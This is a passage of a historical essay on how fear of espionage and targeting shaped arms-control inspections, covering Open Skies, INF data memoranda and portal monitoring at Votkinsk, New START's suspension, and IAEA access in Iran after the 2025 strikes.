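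Other papers suggest that the Americans meant the offer seriously. Livingston Merchant, an American diplomat, attended the meeting on the evening of 20 July at which Eisenhower and his advisers settled the speech. According to his account in the State Department's *July 20, 1955*, nobody argued against the proposal, and the serious debate was over whether to present it alone or in a longer statement on disarmament. At the buffet Eisenhower offered to accept the Soviet inspection plan if the Soviets would accept his, and Khrushchev didn't answer. The following week, with no foreigners in the room, Dulles urged his colleagues not to follow up the proposal as if it were a "propaganda stunt". He wanted to send Moscow a detailed note and wait at least a month before criticising it for not accepting. Stassen already had a group working on the details.

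These private remarks deserve more weight than anything said at the conference, but they aren't conclusive. The officials made them after the offer had been well received in public, and the story about Khrushchev comes from Eisenhower himself. Bohlen also recorded Khrushchev as saying, on the day of the offer, that he was convinced the President was sincere.

Eisenhower does not predict a refusal in any of these papers. They show that his government expected more intelligence if the Soviets agreed and a propaganda success if they refused. He could have made the offer sincerely while knowing that it favoured his side. Some later American offers would be harder to defend in this way. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident that the Soviets would refuse. They add that, for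 the same reason, American officials put little effort into working out their own exposure.

### Partial offers

In November 1956 the Soviet government said it would consider a limited form of aerial inspection, photography in Europe up to 800 kilometres on either side of the line between the two alliances. To the east, this zone would have covered East Germany, Czechoslovakia and most of Poland, but hardly any Soviet territory. It would also have covered the Western countries where the main NATO forces were stationed.

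In April 1957, as part of a proposal to cut conventional forces, the Soviet Union went much further and suggested a second inspection zone in the Far East and North America. It would have covered 7,129,000 square kilometres on the Soviet side and 7,063,000 on the American side, or nearly a third of the Soviet Union and roughly three quarters of the United States. As with the zones that the Americans proposed, similar areas could expose the two countries to different degrees. Much of the bargaining that year was about whether an empty stretch of land was worth as much as one full of bases and factories. The United States also thought that the zone that the Soviet Union proposed in Europe would help to make Germany's division permanent.

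The Western powers replied in August 1957 by offering to open all of the continental United States, Alaska and Canada to inspection in return for the same access to the whole Soviet Union. If the Soviets refused, the West proposed a smaller zone north of the Arctic Circle. Both offers were conditional on an inspection zone in Europe. Moscow responded with its fullest statement of the targeting argument, accusing American and NATO commanders of wanting aerial surveys to locate the most important industrial and communications centres in preparation for an aggressive war. It dismissed the Arctic zone, saying that flights over barren country would yield nothing useful for disarmament or for preventing an attack.

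The second complaint was weak, because bombers flying between the two countries would cross the Arctic. In April 1958 the Soviet Union itself complained to the UN Security Council about American bombers flying towards it over the ice. The United States responded by proposing inspection of the Arctic. Ten of the Council's eleven members voted for the resolution on 2 May, but the Soviet Union vetoed it.

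In 1959 the Soviet government acknowledged to the UN General Assembly that the need to admit inspectors conflicted with the fear that a rival would use what the inspectors learned while both sides were still armed. It proposed increasing inspection in step with disarmament. In the same year it accepted on-site inspection in the Antarctic Treaty, which put none of its military secrets at risk. Coe and Vaynman take this as a sign that ideology and unfamiliarity with inspections were not why it refused them elsewhere.

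Under the Soviet plan, inspection would begin only as weapons were eliminated. As the Americans had pointed out from the start, this meant nobody could check the early reductions, when each side would have the most to hide and the most to lose from being cheated. The American plan put inspection first, so the Soviet Union would have given up its secrecy at once in return for reductions that might never follow.

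### Spy planes and satellites

The United States photographed the Soviet Union from the air despite the refusal. On 4 July 1956 a U-2, a CIA aircraft that flew at about 70,000 feet, made the first of its flights over Moscow and Leningrad. Others followed intermittently for four years. The State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960* links the programme to the failure at Geneva and to Khrushchev's claims that he had numerous long-range missiles. The link is weaker for the aircraft itself, because Eisenhower had approved its development in late 1954, months before he proposed legal aerial inspection to the Soviets. Their refusal left him to choose between flying without permission and doing without the pictures.

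Soviet radar tracked the flights, but the government said nothing in public, since a protest would have revealed that it couldn't shoot the planes down. On 1 May 1960 it shot one down and captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers. American officials claimed that a weather plane had strayed off course, until Khrushchev announced that Powers was alive. On 11 May Eisenhower took responsibility and said that without an open skies agreement such flights were necessary for national defence.

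At the Paris summit a few days later, the two men repeated their argument from the Geneva buffet with far more anger. The Internet Modern History Sourcebook prints their statements as *Khrushchev and Eisenhower* (1960). Khrushchev said everyone knew that governments made spy flights with the aim of starting a war. Eisenhower called espionage a "distasteful necessity" where nations distrust each other's intentions, and said its purpose was to protect against surprise attack. He announced that he had suspended the flights and said that, if the summit failed, he would propose United Nations aerial surveillance of every country willing to accept it. Khrushchev demanded an apology, Eisenhower refused, and the summit collapsed.

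Satellites soon took over from the U-2. They photographed the Soviet Union without entering its airspace or putting a pilot at risk. The United States could now collect much of the information Khrushchev had refused to give away in 1955, and the Soviet Union could photograph America in the same way. Satellites later helped make SALT I possible without inspectors, but they could not show what was underground.

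### Three inspections or seven

Underground explosions made a ban on nuclear tests hard to verify. Seismometers could detect a test at a distance but could not always tell it from an earthquake. In doubtful cases, the United States and Britain wanted to send inspectors to the site. The Soviet Union accepted that extra information might be needed, but said in the early talks that a state should be free to decline a visit. It argued that compulsory inspections would let foreigners collect information irrelevant to the test ban, which it considered espionage.

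By early 1963 Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could live with, not seismologists' calculations. The technical evidence left plenty of room for judgement. For example, a state could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how easily it could dig one and keep it secret. Opponents of the test ban stressed that this might be possible, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught.

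In a secret paper that year for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, American analysts ranked military vulnerability first among Soviet fears about inspection, because access to Soviet territory might reveal more targets and make it easier to destroy Soviet weapons in a first strike. They thought the Soviet leadership also objected to any authority on its soil that it didn't control.

Fear of espionage explains Soviet resistance to compulsory inspection better than it explains the gap between three and seven inspections a year. Four more annual visits to the sites of suspicious tremors would have shown foreigners somewhat more of the country, but Khrushchev had already made the bigger concession of letting them in at all. The two sides also still disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. How much intelligence inspectors could collect would have depended at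 least as much on where they could go, how long they stayed and what equipment they carried as on the number of visits. The treaty that the two sides signed later in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the one kind that seemed to need inspectors.

### The treaty of 1992

Governments took up Open Skies again in 1989, as the Cold War was ending. Members of NATO and of the former Warsaw Pact signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992, and it came into force ten years later. It allowed each party a quota of flights over the others and dealt with the espionage objection by restricting those flights. The parties agreed on which types of sensor a plane could carry and how sharp the images could be. Ordinary cameras were limited to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Officials of the observed state flew on board,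 and any member could obtain copies of the pictures.

The plan that the United States gave the UN in 1955 had already included a representative of the host country on every flight, but it would have let each side use its own aircraft and cameras for unlimited reconnaissance. Under the treaty, the host could check what the cameras were able to record, which is the kind of control that Vaynman thinks makes cooperative monitoring easier to accept. Countries without spy satellites also benefited from the flights because the pictures were shared.

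The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021. The limits on the cameras had met part of the Soviet objection, since an image with a resolution of 30 centimetres shows little about how a weapon works. But they did not hide where targets were, because a power station or a bridge is easy to recognise in a much blurrier picture. The industrial and communications centres that Moscow had worried about in 1957 were targets of this kind.

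## Data exchanges and the fear of targeting lists

In 1957 the Soviet government objected that aerial surveys would show NATO which places to bomb. Thirty years later, with the INF Treaty, it gave the United States a list of its own missile bases with map coordinates, as part of an exchange in which each government declared what missiles it had and where it kept them. A declaration doesn't let foreigners into the country, and the declaring government writes it, but the other side's war planners can still use it as a targeting list.

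### What a declaration adds to satellite pictures

A state with good satellites learns less from a declaration than a state without them, but the declaration still confirms what its analysts have only inferred from images. It also gives a building's function and the number of weapons inside, details that a roof hides from satellites. Regular updates show how the numbers change. If the declaration is complete, it establishes that there is nothing else, which photographs can't do.

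Declared locations make cheating easier to prove. Under the INF Treaty, a missile could legally be only in a declared area, at a declared facility or in transit between them, so a photograph of one anywhere else would show a violation, whatever the missile was doing there.

A government can lie in a declaration, so inspectors check it by visiting a sample of the sites. Suppose a state declares 100 sites and gives false figures for five. Inspectors who choose 20 sites at random have about a 68% chance of visiting at least one of the five. This works only if the state has declared a figure for each site, because an inspector who finds nine missiles at a base can conclude very little from a national total. The site-by-site figures make lying risky, but they are also the part of the declaration most useful for planning an attack.

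### The INF data memorandum

The U.S. State Department's *Treaty Between The United States Of America And The Union Of Soviet Socialist Republics* includes the data memorandum, in which both governments gave their holdings as of 1 November 1987, five weeks before they signed.

| Declared holdings | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles | 689 | 826 |
| Launchers for them | 282 | 608 |
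| Shorter-range missiles | 170 | 926 |
| Launchers for them | 1 | 237 |

The Soviet Union also declared 84 cruise missiles of a type that it had tested but never deployed.

The memorandum breaks these totals down by place. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, counts 133 Soviet sites in three countries and 34 American sites in six, although the bases and facilities in his American table add up to 33. The sites include operating bases, factories, depots, repair shops, test ranges and training schools. For each one, the governments listed the missiles, launchers and support equipment, down to the number of propellant tanks.

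The memorandum gave coordinates for nearly all the operating bases to one second of latitude, or about 30 metres. Richter puts the accuracy of the Soviet SS-20, the missile that most worried NATO, at an estimated 300 metres, so the coordinates were much more precise than was needed to aim such a weapon at a base. Coordinates for most of the depots and repair shops are exact only to the minute, or nearly two kilometres. The two sides also attached site diagrams showing the boundaries and centre of each operating base and of agreed support facilities. Photographs and tables of lengths, weights and diameters let inspectors recognise what they were counting.

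Some of the figures were new to the other side. The 82 Soviet launchers that US agencies had badly underestimated match the memorandum's entries for the SS-23 at seven bases. One of those bases, Bayram-Ali in Soviet Central Asia, had 12 launchers and no missiles. The Soviet Union also declared that a depot at Kolosovo held 185 of its 356 non-deployed intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could photograph the depot, but they would have had trouble showing that it held more than half of the reserve.

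The memorandum also gave allies new information. The official number of American Pershing II missiles in West Germany was 108, but the memorandum listed 120 at three bases there because it counted spares. According to Richter, this worried some members of the West German government.

The two governments left the information they most wanted to protect out of the memorandum. It gives the maximum number of warheads each type of missile could carry, but it doesn't cover the nuclear warheads themselves, which the treaty neither counted nor required anyone to dismantle. It also doesn't describe how the missiles' guidance worked. Either government could remove the warhead and guidance parts from a missile before destroying it.

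Every six months each government had to report all changes to its figures, including those still under way. It also had to report any movement of missiles between sites, but only within 48 hours after they arrived. A journey could last up to 25 days, so the other side might not hear of it until almost four weeks after it began. The report gave the route, with a position for at least every fourth day. Inspectors could use this to reconcile their counts, but an attacker would learn only where the missiles had been.

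Each government was responsible for the accuracy of only its own data, so the United States could sign without endorsing the Soviet figures or revealing how far they differed from its own estimates.

### When a list helps an attacker

A list changes what an attacker can do if it contains information that the attacker needs, doesn't already have, and can still rely on when the attack comes. The location of a large fixed base is usually already known from satellite imagery, but the contents of a depot may meet all three conditions, at least until the owner moves them.

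For mobile weapons, the list goes out of date as soon as a crisis starts. The SS-20 travelled on trucks, and the Soviet Union declared an area around each base in which its launchers could operate. Calculated from its corner coordinates, the area for the nine launchers at Postavy, in Belarus, covers about 1,500 square kilometres. Knowing the base's location would have helped the United States only in a surprise attack, before the launchers left.

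A complete list of weapons matters most to a government considering a disarming strike, an attack meant to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before any can be fired. Even a few surviving weapons could destroy the attacker's cities. Satellites can reveal many bases but can't show that no others exist. A full declaration could remove that doubt if the attacker believed it. States that have few weapons and depend on hiding them therefore fear a targeting list most.

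The two superpowers were in a different position. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, puts their nuclear stockpiles before the reductions at about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads, and the INF list gave neither side a way to destroy the weapons it didn't cover. The treaty also required both governments to destroy the listed missiles within three years, so most of the list soon lost its value as a guide to targets, though some of the factories stayed in use. The list's weakness as a safeguard appeared much later, when, as Perkovich notes, Russia broke the treaty by deploying a banned missile.

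The same test applies to other kinds of list, such as the records of Iraqi sites that UN inspectors built up in the 1990s, or a register of AI data centres, which are easy to photograph, though it is hard to tell from a photograph what they are used for. The result is different for people, because an attacker may learn from inspection records about a scientist whom no satellite could have identified.

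### New START and the war in Ukraine

New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles. The two governments exchanged data on their missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year. Inspectors visited bases to check the figures.

In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia announced it was suspending American inspections of its sites. According to the news site SpaceWar, Moscow accused Washington of obstructing Russia's own inspections, which Washington denied. The United States later declared that Russia had broken the treaty by refusing inspections.

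In his address to parliament on 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin alleged that the West was directly involved in Ukrainian attempts to strike Russia's strategic aviation and now wanted to inspect Russian defence facilities as well, according to European Security & Defence's *Putin calls halt to New START* (2023). He also complained that the United States left Russian requests for inspections unanswered or rejected them on formal grounds, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin's first address to Parliament since start of war* (2023) reported. He then suspended Russia's participation in New START.

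Putin objected to what inspectors might see on future visits. Neither outlet quotes him as claiming that treaty data or earlier inspections had helped Ukraine hit anything. The locations of the bomber bases were already known, since Russia had declared them for more than a decade and long runways are hard to hide. But inspectors on a base could have learned facts that go out of date sooner, such as how many bombers were fit to fly or how quickly crews were repairing damage, and their government was arming the country attacking those bases. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the war made the trade-off more severe, although the treaty's procedures had not changed.

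Fear of targeting doesn't explain everything Russia suspended. According to the Arms Control Association's *Putin's Reckless Decision to "Suspend" New START Will Increase Chances of Global Nuclear Arms Race*, Putin's remarks implied an end to inspections, data sharing and meetings of the treaty's joint commission. The data covered submarines and missile silos as well as bombers, and a list of silos that both sides had known about for decades was of little use to Ukraine. The Association also notes that the treaty has no provision for such a suspension.

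According to SpaceWar, Russia's Foreign Ministry also cited Washington's "extreme hostility" and accused the United States of reclassifying some weapons so that the treaty no longer covered them. It said the suspension could be reversed if Washington showed political will. *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), from the Polish research institute PISM, interprets the decision as an attempt to frighten the West into concessions over Ukraine. That motive explains the breadth of the suspension better than fear for the bomber bases does, although the fear may also have been real.

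The research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) quotes the ministry's promise to observe the treaty's numerical limits and to keep notifying the United States of missile launches under a 1988 agreement. Russia no longer allowed inspections or shared treaty data, so the United States had to judge by its own means whether Russia was keeping to the limits. The promise covered only the life of the treaty, which ended in February 2026.

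### Iran and the strikes of June 2025

Iran accounts for its nuclear material and describes its plants in declarations to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, whose inspectors visit to check them. A hostile government sees only what the agency reports to its member states, unless somebody leaks or steals the rest.

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran, including its nuclear sites. The United States joined later that month, and the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (5)* (2025) confirmed that American aircraft had hit Fordow, Natanz and Esfahan.

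Iranian officials and newspapers have since accused the agency of several different things. In June 2025 The Jerusalem Post quoted an Iranian accusation that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had made it a partner to the war. This complaint concerned the political effect of Grossi's reports, not the passing of secrets. According to Al Jazeera's *Iran hardens stance against IAEA and its chief in wake of US-Israel attacks* (2025), the hardline newspaper *Kayhan* claimed that documents showed Grossi was an Israeli spy. Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025) reports the charge most relevant here, that the agency gave confidential details of Iranian facilities to Israel and the United States.

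Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, made the charge more specific that November. Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog's credibility* (2025) reports that he said the first site struck was a plant making fuel plates for a research reactor in Tehran. In the version published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *Iranian Official Accuses IAEA of Tipping Israel Off About Nuclear Sites* (2025), he said only the agency had known about the plant.

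Eslami's charge is an inference. He can know whom Iran told about the plant, but not who else had found out. Israel clearly had other sources inside Iran, because its opening attacks also killed the country's top military leaders, whose locations would not appear in any nuclear declaration. The agency may still have leaked the information, but an accurate strike on a declared site is weak evidence that it did.

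The charge can't apply to at least one plant, because the agency never knew its exact location. Iran told the agency about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the bombing started. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), summarising press reports of a confidential agency document, states that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the facility is.

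The locations of Natanz and Fordow had been public for years, so the agency could not have leaked them. But inspectors knew more than the public about the inside of such plants, including which halls held working centrifuges and where staff stored the enriched uranium. These details would help an attacker decide where to aim, so Iran had good reason to fear that someone would pass them on, whether or not anyone did.

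The strikes also gave Iran a reason to refuse further access. According to the IAEA, inspectors had checked Iran's stock of more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, a few days before the first attack. They have not seen it since. A new war that began on 28 February 2026 brought more strikes on nuclear sites. In September 2026 the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports.

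As of 19 November 2026 the agency still had no access to the sites bombed in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that its only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's statement that no technical obstacle prevented a return. A few days earlier, Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, had said that no inspector would enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's terms had been met, as reported by the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency argued that blaming Iran for the interruption reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* by the state broadcaster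 Press TV (2026).

Inspectors now most need to find out where the uranium is, which is what an attacker would most like to know. Inspectors would also see how much damage the bombs had done, which would help in planning another raid. Israel and the United States may not know these facts, so the fear of a targeting list is much stronger here than it was for sites, such as enrichment plants, whose locations were already public.

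Iran's refusal is consistent with this fear, but also with an attempt to divert the uranium to a weapon. Grossi has said the agency can't confirm that the programme is peaceful without information and access. Libnanews points out that the agency's inability to rule out diversion isn't evidence of diversion.

### Lists of places not to attack

India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear sites to protect them from attack. Under an agreement they negotiated in 1988, each promises not to attack the civilian nuclear facilities that the other declares on its list. Perkovich reports that the two countries have implemented the agreement but have never held an official dialogue on nuclear arms control.

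The agreement limits no weapons, so the lists contain no declared totals to verify. They define which sites the promise covers. A government that leaves a site off its list keeps the site secret but gives up the protection, so it has an incentive to declare the reactors its rival knows about and little incentive to reveal a hidden one. The exchange therefore probably reveals little, but it also does little to protect secret facilities, which an enemy would have the most reason to strike.

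An attacker who broke the promise could use the same list. The bargain is plausible because each country has reactors that the other could hit, and an attack on a reactor could release radioactive material over a wide area. Iran had no such bargain, because a declaration to the IAEA doesn't commit Israel or the United States not to attack the declared sites.

Nobody can verify in peacetime that a government will keep such a promise in a war. The lists are still useful before a war, because military planners who intend to keep the promise have to know which buildings to avoid. A government that bombed a listed reactor would also struggle to claim it hadn't known what the building was.

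## Resident inspectors at the missile factory gate

A government can declare that one of its factories has stopped making a banned missile, but its rivals still don't know what leaves the factory. In the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to let the other's inspectors live near one of its missile plants and check the traffic coming out, day and night, for 13 years. They called this continuous portal monitoring, where the portal was the factory gate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, part of the American inspection agency's official history, neither country had accepted round-the-clock inspection of its arms plants before.

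Each side could station up to 30 inspectors. On 2 July 1988 an American team began work at the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, near a town in the Ural foothills that was closed to foreigners. Three days later a Soviet team started work at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until June 1987.

Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20, which the INF Treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty didn't restrict. The two missiles look much alike from outside, so the Americans had to examine SS-25s closely to make sure that none was an SS-20.

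### What the inspectors could do

The inspectors worked from buildings by the gate and walked the perimeter, but did not enter the factories. They could stop any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. At Magna, the size threshold for cargo was the first stage of a Pershing II, 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left the plant each week. Soviet inspectors watched every departing vehicle and at first measured the large ones with a tape and a rod, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

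The Americans brought much more equipment to Votkinsk. According to General Roland Lajoie in *The INF Treaty*, the equipment his organisation, the US On-Site Inspection Agency, installed there included television cameras, ground sensors that set off an alarm when a vehicle left, and an infrared device that compared the outline of each load with that of an SS-20. Inspectors stopped every railcar carrying a missile, climbed in and measured the canister that held it. Eight times a year they could ask the plant to open the front of a canister so they could look inside.

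| | Votkinsk | Magna |
|---|---|---|
| Banned missile | SS-20 | Pershing II |
| What the plant still made | SS-25 intercontinental missiles | Other rocket motors |
| Perimeter to patrol | 4.7 km | About 3.2 km of double fence |
| X-ray machine for missiles | In use from March 1990 | The Soviet Union chose not to install one |
| Permanent housing | Dormitories next to the plant | Apartments about 13 km away |

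Off duty, the Americans could travel up to 30 miles from the Votkinsk plant, but only with a Soviet escort. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who also took shifts at the gate, described the restrictions in a 1992 letter that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces. Thirty people lived on about two and a half acres. They had to ask a full day ahead to leave, and the hosts refused about half the time.

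The Soviet inspectors had a swimming pool and a tennis court, and they spoke at local service clubs. American escorts drove them everywhere, and they could not visit private homes. Customs officers routinely searched their luggage.

### Why the inspectors stayed outside

At first the United States asked for far more. In March 1987 it proposed that each side station officials permanently in the other's country and visit suspect sites. The package covered the factories, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* called it probably the most sweeping that any government had put forward in arms negotiations. By August the options included visits to any suspected plant on two hours' notice and six teams of 100 inspectors in each country. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Glasnost Watch and more* (1987) reported that Frank Carlucci, President Reagan's national security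 adviser, acknowledged that intelligence officials disagreed about the short-notice visits and that some wanted exemptions.

Later that month Washington dropped the resident inspectors and sharply reduced the number of visits to suspect sites. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* reports two explanations from officials. Some said the change removed provisions that Moscow could have used to spy on Western facilities unrelated to arms control. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger warned that the Soviets might use verification to acquire "a great deal more of our technology". The State Department instead cited Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's new agreement to eliminate the missiles completely. Under the earlier plan each side would have kept 100 warheads. A total ban is easier to police, and a factory that made only banned missiles would have to close.

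Both explanations are probably true. The ban explains the loss of the factory inspectors, but not why worry about espionage seems to have grown once Gorbachev endorsed strict verification. While Moscow refused inspections, American officials could demand them without thinking much about Soviet inspectors in American plants. A 1983 study for the Pentagon, *An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification* by Baker, Hart and Doherty, had concluded that inspections would have to be fairly intrusive to be of most use, and that the United States and its allies might not accept them.

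Some American demands for intrusive inspection may not have been sincere. A participant wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that parts of the Reagan administration had wanted no agreement and argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections because they were unrealistic, giving the example of Soviet inspectors searching commercial laboratories. By 1987 the Soviet side was making most of the more intrusive proposals, according to the National Security Archive (2019), so the two governments had largely exchanged their 1955 positions.

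The draft treaty again provided for resident inspectors that autumn because the State Department's argument didn't work for Votkinsk, which also made a legal missile and so would not have to close. The Los Angeles Times' *Pact Would Create Most Intrusive Scheme Ever to Monitor Compliance* reported in September that US officials thought the Soviets were most likely to cheat at such factories. In November Moscow accepted inspectors at the gate, and the United States had to admit Soviet inspectors to one of its own plants in return.

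Lajoie stressed that his teams could visit only the places listed in the treaty and check only the systems it covered, not inspect "anyplace, anytime." In practice, Soviet officials also tried to limit access. They first told the Americans that an SS-20 became so unstable outside its climate-controlled canister that nobody ever took it out, and only later agreed to remove one and take it apart for measurement.

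### What a resident team could learn

The American inspectors at Votkinsk could learn the SS-25's production rate without doing anything improper. They stopped every railcar carrying a missile, so they knew how many missiles left the plant and when. The INF Treaty did not limit the SS-25, and the Soviet Union had no obligation to disclose how many it built, but inspectors who checked each missile couldn't avoid counting them. Several weeks without a railcar would also have suggested trouble on the assembly line or with a supplier.

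The treaty also let the inspectors measure the canister and occasionally look at the upper part of the missile inside. Lajoie noted that his inspectors were "poking around" an intercontinental missile to verify a treaty about shorter-range ones.

People who watch a gate day and night for years also get to know the plant's working hours and its problems. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector, knew that the town depended almost entirely on the factory and that the Defence Ministry fined it for late deliveries. Sanders investigated the local medical system and wrote down her opinions of it because she had to know what care was available if an inspector fell ill. Her notes would also have interested an analyst studying living conditions in a region that few foreigners had seen.

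The Soviet team in Utah probably learned less from its gate, because the plant it watched no longer made the banned motors. The plant still made other motors, and some of the larger ones had to pass the inspectors. One photograph in the official history shows Soviet inspectors in anti-static suits examining a motor that had just left the plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Hercules company put up a double fence nine feet high to separate the former Pershing area from the rest of the large complex, and it trained all its employees in security precautions.

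American counterintelligence officials worried more about where the inspectors lived. They told the Los Angeles Times (*8 Soviet Missile Pact Inspectors Barred as Spies*, 1988) that the Soviet Union had listening posts and agents on both coasts but none in the middle of the country. American guards could not enter the inspectors' private quarters, where an engineer might modify equipment from an ordinary electronics shop to eavesdrop on the area. Rules about what inspectors could measure at the gate would not have reduced this risk, because it came from having foreigners stay for years.

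### Who the inspectors were

In 1988 the United States had no trained arms inspectors, but it had officers and linguists who spoke Russian and knew the Soviet military, many of them from intelligence work. Scott Ritter, then a Marine Corps lieutenant and intelligence officer, lists their backgrounds in Truthdig's *Arms Control, With a Heart*. Some had served on submarines, on reconnaissance aircraft or at listening posts, and others at embassies in the Soviet bloc. Lajoie had commanded Major Nicholson's unit, the American liaison mission in East Germany. Colonels Douglas Englund and George Connell, who took turns commanding at Votkinsk, had been military attachés in Moscow.

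Up to 23 of the 30 people at the Votkinsk gate came from a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, which sent engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, medical staff and cooks.

Ritter, who later inspected weapons in Iraq for the UN, joined the agency's counterintelligence staff. Its job was to stop the Soviets from recruiting Americans. He drew up a plan to give lie-detector tests to randomly chosen members of the Votkinsk team and to add three counterintelligence officers to the portal staff. Englund called the plan lunacy. Lajoie took one of the tests himself and then quietly ended the testing. He kept the three posts but let Englund choose and command the officers. Englund then sent Ritter to Votkinsk with the advance party in June 1988, as its counterintelligence officer, with instructions to keep his eyes open and his mouth shut. Ritter told this story about thirty years later,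 in a tribute to Englund.

The Americans who received Soviet inspectors also included counterintelligence officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. Escorts rehearsed what they would do if an inspector asked to defect. Lajoie thought the early rehearsals put too many security people too close to the visitors.

Less is known about the Soviet side. Before the inspections began, the United States rejected eight of Moscow's proposed inspectors, seven of them meant for Magna, because it suspected that they were spies. The newspaper's sources linked all eight to past intelligence work, though not necessarily against the United States. This is good evidence that Moscow tried to send people with intelligence backgrounds, but it doesn't show that anyone who served at Magna was a spy. American agencies had long argued over whether to keep known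 agents out or let some in and watch whom they met, so the lack of further rejections doesn't prove that the other proposed inspectors weren't spies.

At Votkinsk, the local KGB assumed that all 30 Americans were spies, according to Lifflander's memoir, as cited in *A Tale of Love and Friendship at the End of the Cold War* (Bodner, 2014). The memoir also says that the woman Lifflander later married was supposed to watch him for the KGB. He had wanted to be a spy since childhood, and at 14 he wrote to the CIA, which told him that it didn't enrol schoolchildren. The memoir is comic and gives one man's view, but the KGB had good reason to watch foreigners living beside one of the Soviet Union's most secret factories.

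These cases partly test Vaynman's claim, for which she cites no source, that American and Soviet teams routinely had an intelligence component that both sides quietly accepted. The American record strongly supports her if she means that the teams included people with intelligence training, but the evidence from the two gates is much weaker if she means that inspectors had orders to collect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The United States chose former attachés and liaison officers partly because it had few other people who could do the job, and Ritter's assignment was defensive.

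There is better evidence that both sides accepted this. The Soviet authorities rejected none of the Americans, although their army had dealt with Lajoie's liaison mission for years and knew exactly what it did. The United States did keep out the eight men, but it was not required to give a reason, and as far as the newspaper could learn, Moscow did not complain.

### The X-ray machine

The American inspectors at Votkinsk needed a way to tell the SS-20 from the SS-25. Lajoie reported that the missiles' second stages were within six inches of being identical, and that an inspector looking into an open canister could hardly see past the third stage. In theory, the plant could have hidden an SS-20 inside a sleeve that made it look like an SS-25. Lajoie didn't think this was the most likely way to cheat, given that 30 Americans lived at the gate, but Washington wanted to rule it out. The treaty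 therefore authorised CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that would measure the second stage of every missile leaving by rail.

CargoScan was late. Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the treaty, cited the delays as a reason to abandon it. Ritter mostly blames the American side, which had not supplied technical documents that the treaty required, and the laboratory preparing the machine. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum on inspection procedures that covered CargoScan, and in early 1990 American experts declared it ready.

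Soviet officials disagreed and, according to the official history, raised questions about storing data on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Lifflander (2015), in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, adds that they feared the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and the pictures might reveal details of its design. The concern about tape fits the concern about design, because specialists can study a recorded image for as long as they like and for any purpose.

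On 1 March 1990 a railcar with a missile came out of the gate. The inspectors measured it, and Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American commander, asked to scan it. The Soviets refused. The two sides agreed to move the car into a building in the American compound, where it stayed under joint watch for more than a week while the governments talked. Lifflander remembers the Soviet guards putting down their rifles while the Americans threw a foam football around. The factory was being fined for late delivery and asked half-jokingly whether the Americans would help pay the $27,000 it already owed.

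On the evening of 9 March the Soviets announced that the car would leave. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights. He called for photographs and asked the plant to open the canister, which it did. Inspectors saw three stages, the number in an SS-25; an SS-20 has two. The car left without a scan, and so did two more later that day, after the inspectors had checked them by hand. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze.

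The opened canister made it less likely that the refusal was the start of cheating, at least for the first missile, though anyone in Washington who already distrusted Moscow could have seen it that way. If the plant had been hiding an SS-20 in that car, it would have had little reason to leave the car with the inspectors for eight days and then open the lid. Ritter writes that the inspectors declared violations, while Lifflander recalls that the United States settled on the milder word "ambiguity" for the incident. Both may be right, since the team at the gate and the government in Washington had different reasons for choosing their words.

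Experts from both governments then spent five days in Votkinsk going through the procedures and technical questions with the inspectors and plant officials. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do what the December memorandum required. By the end of the month it was scanning railcars.

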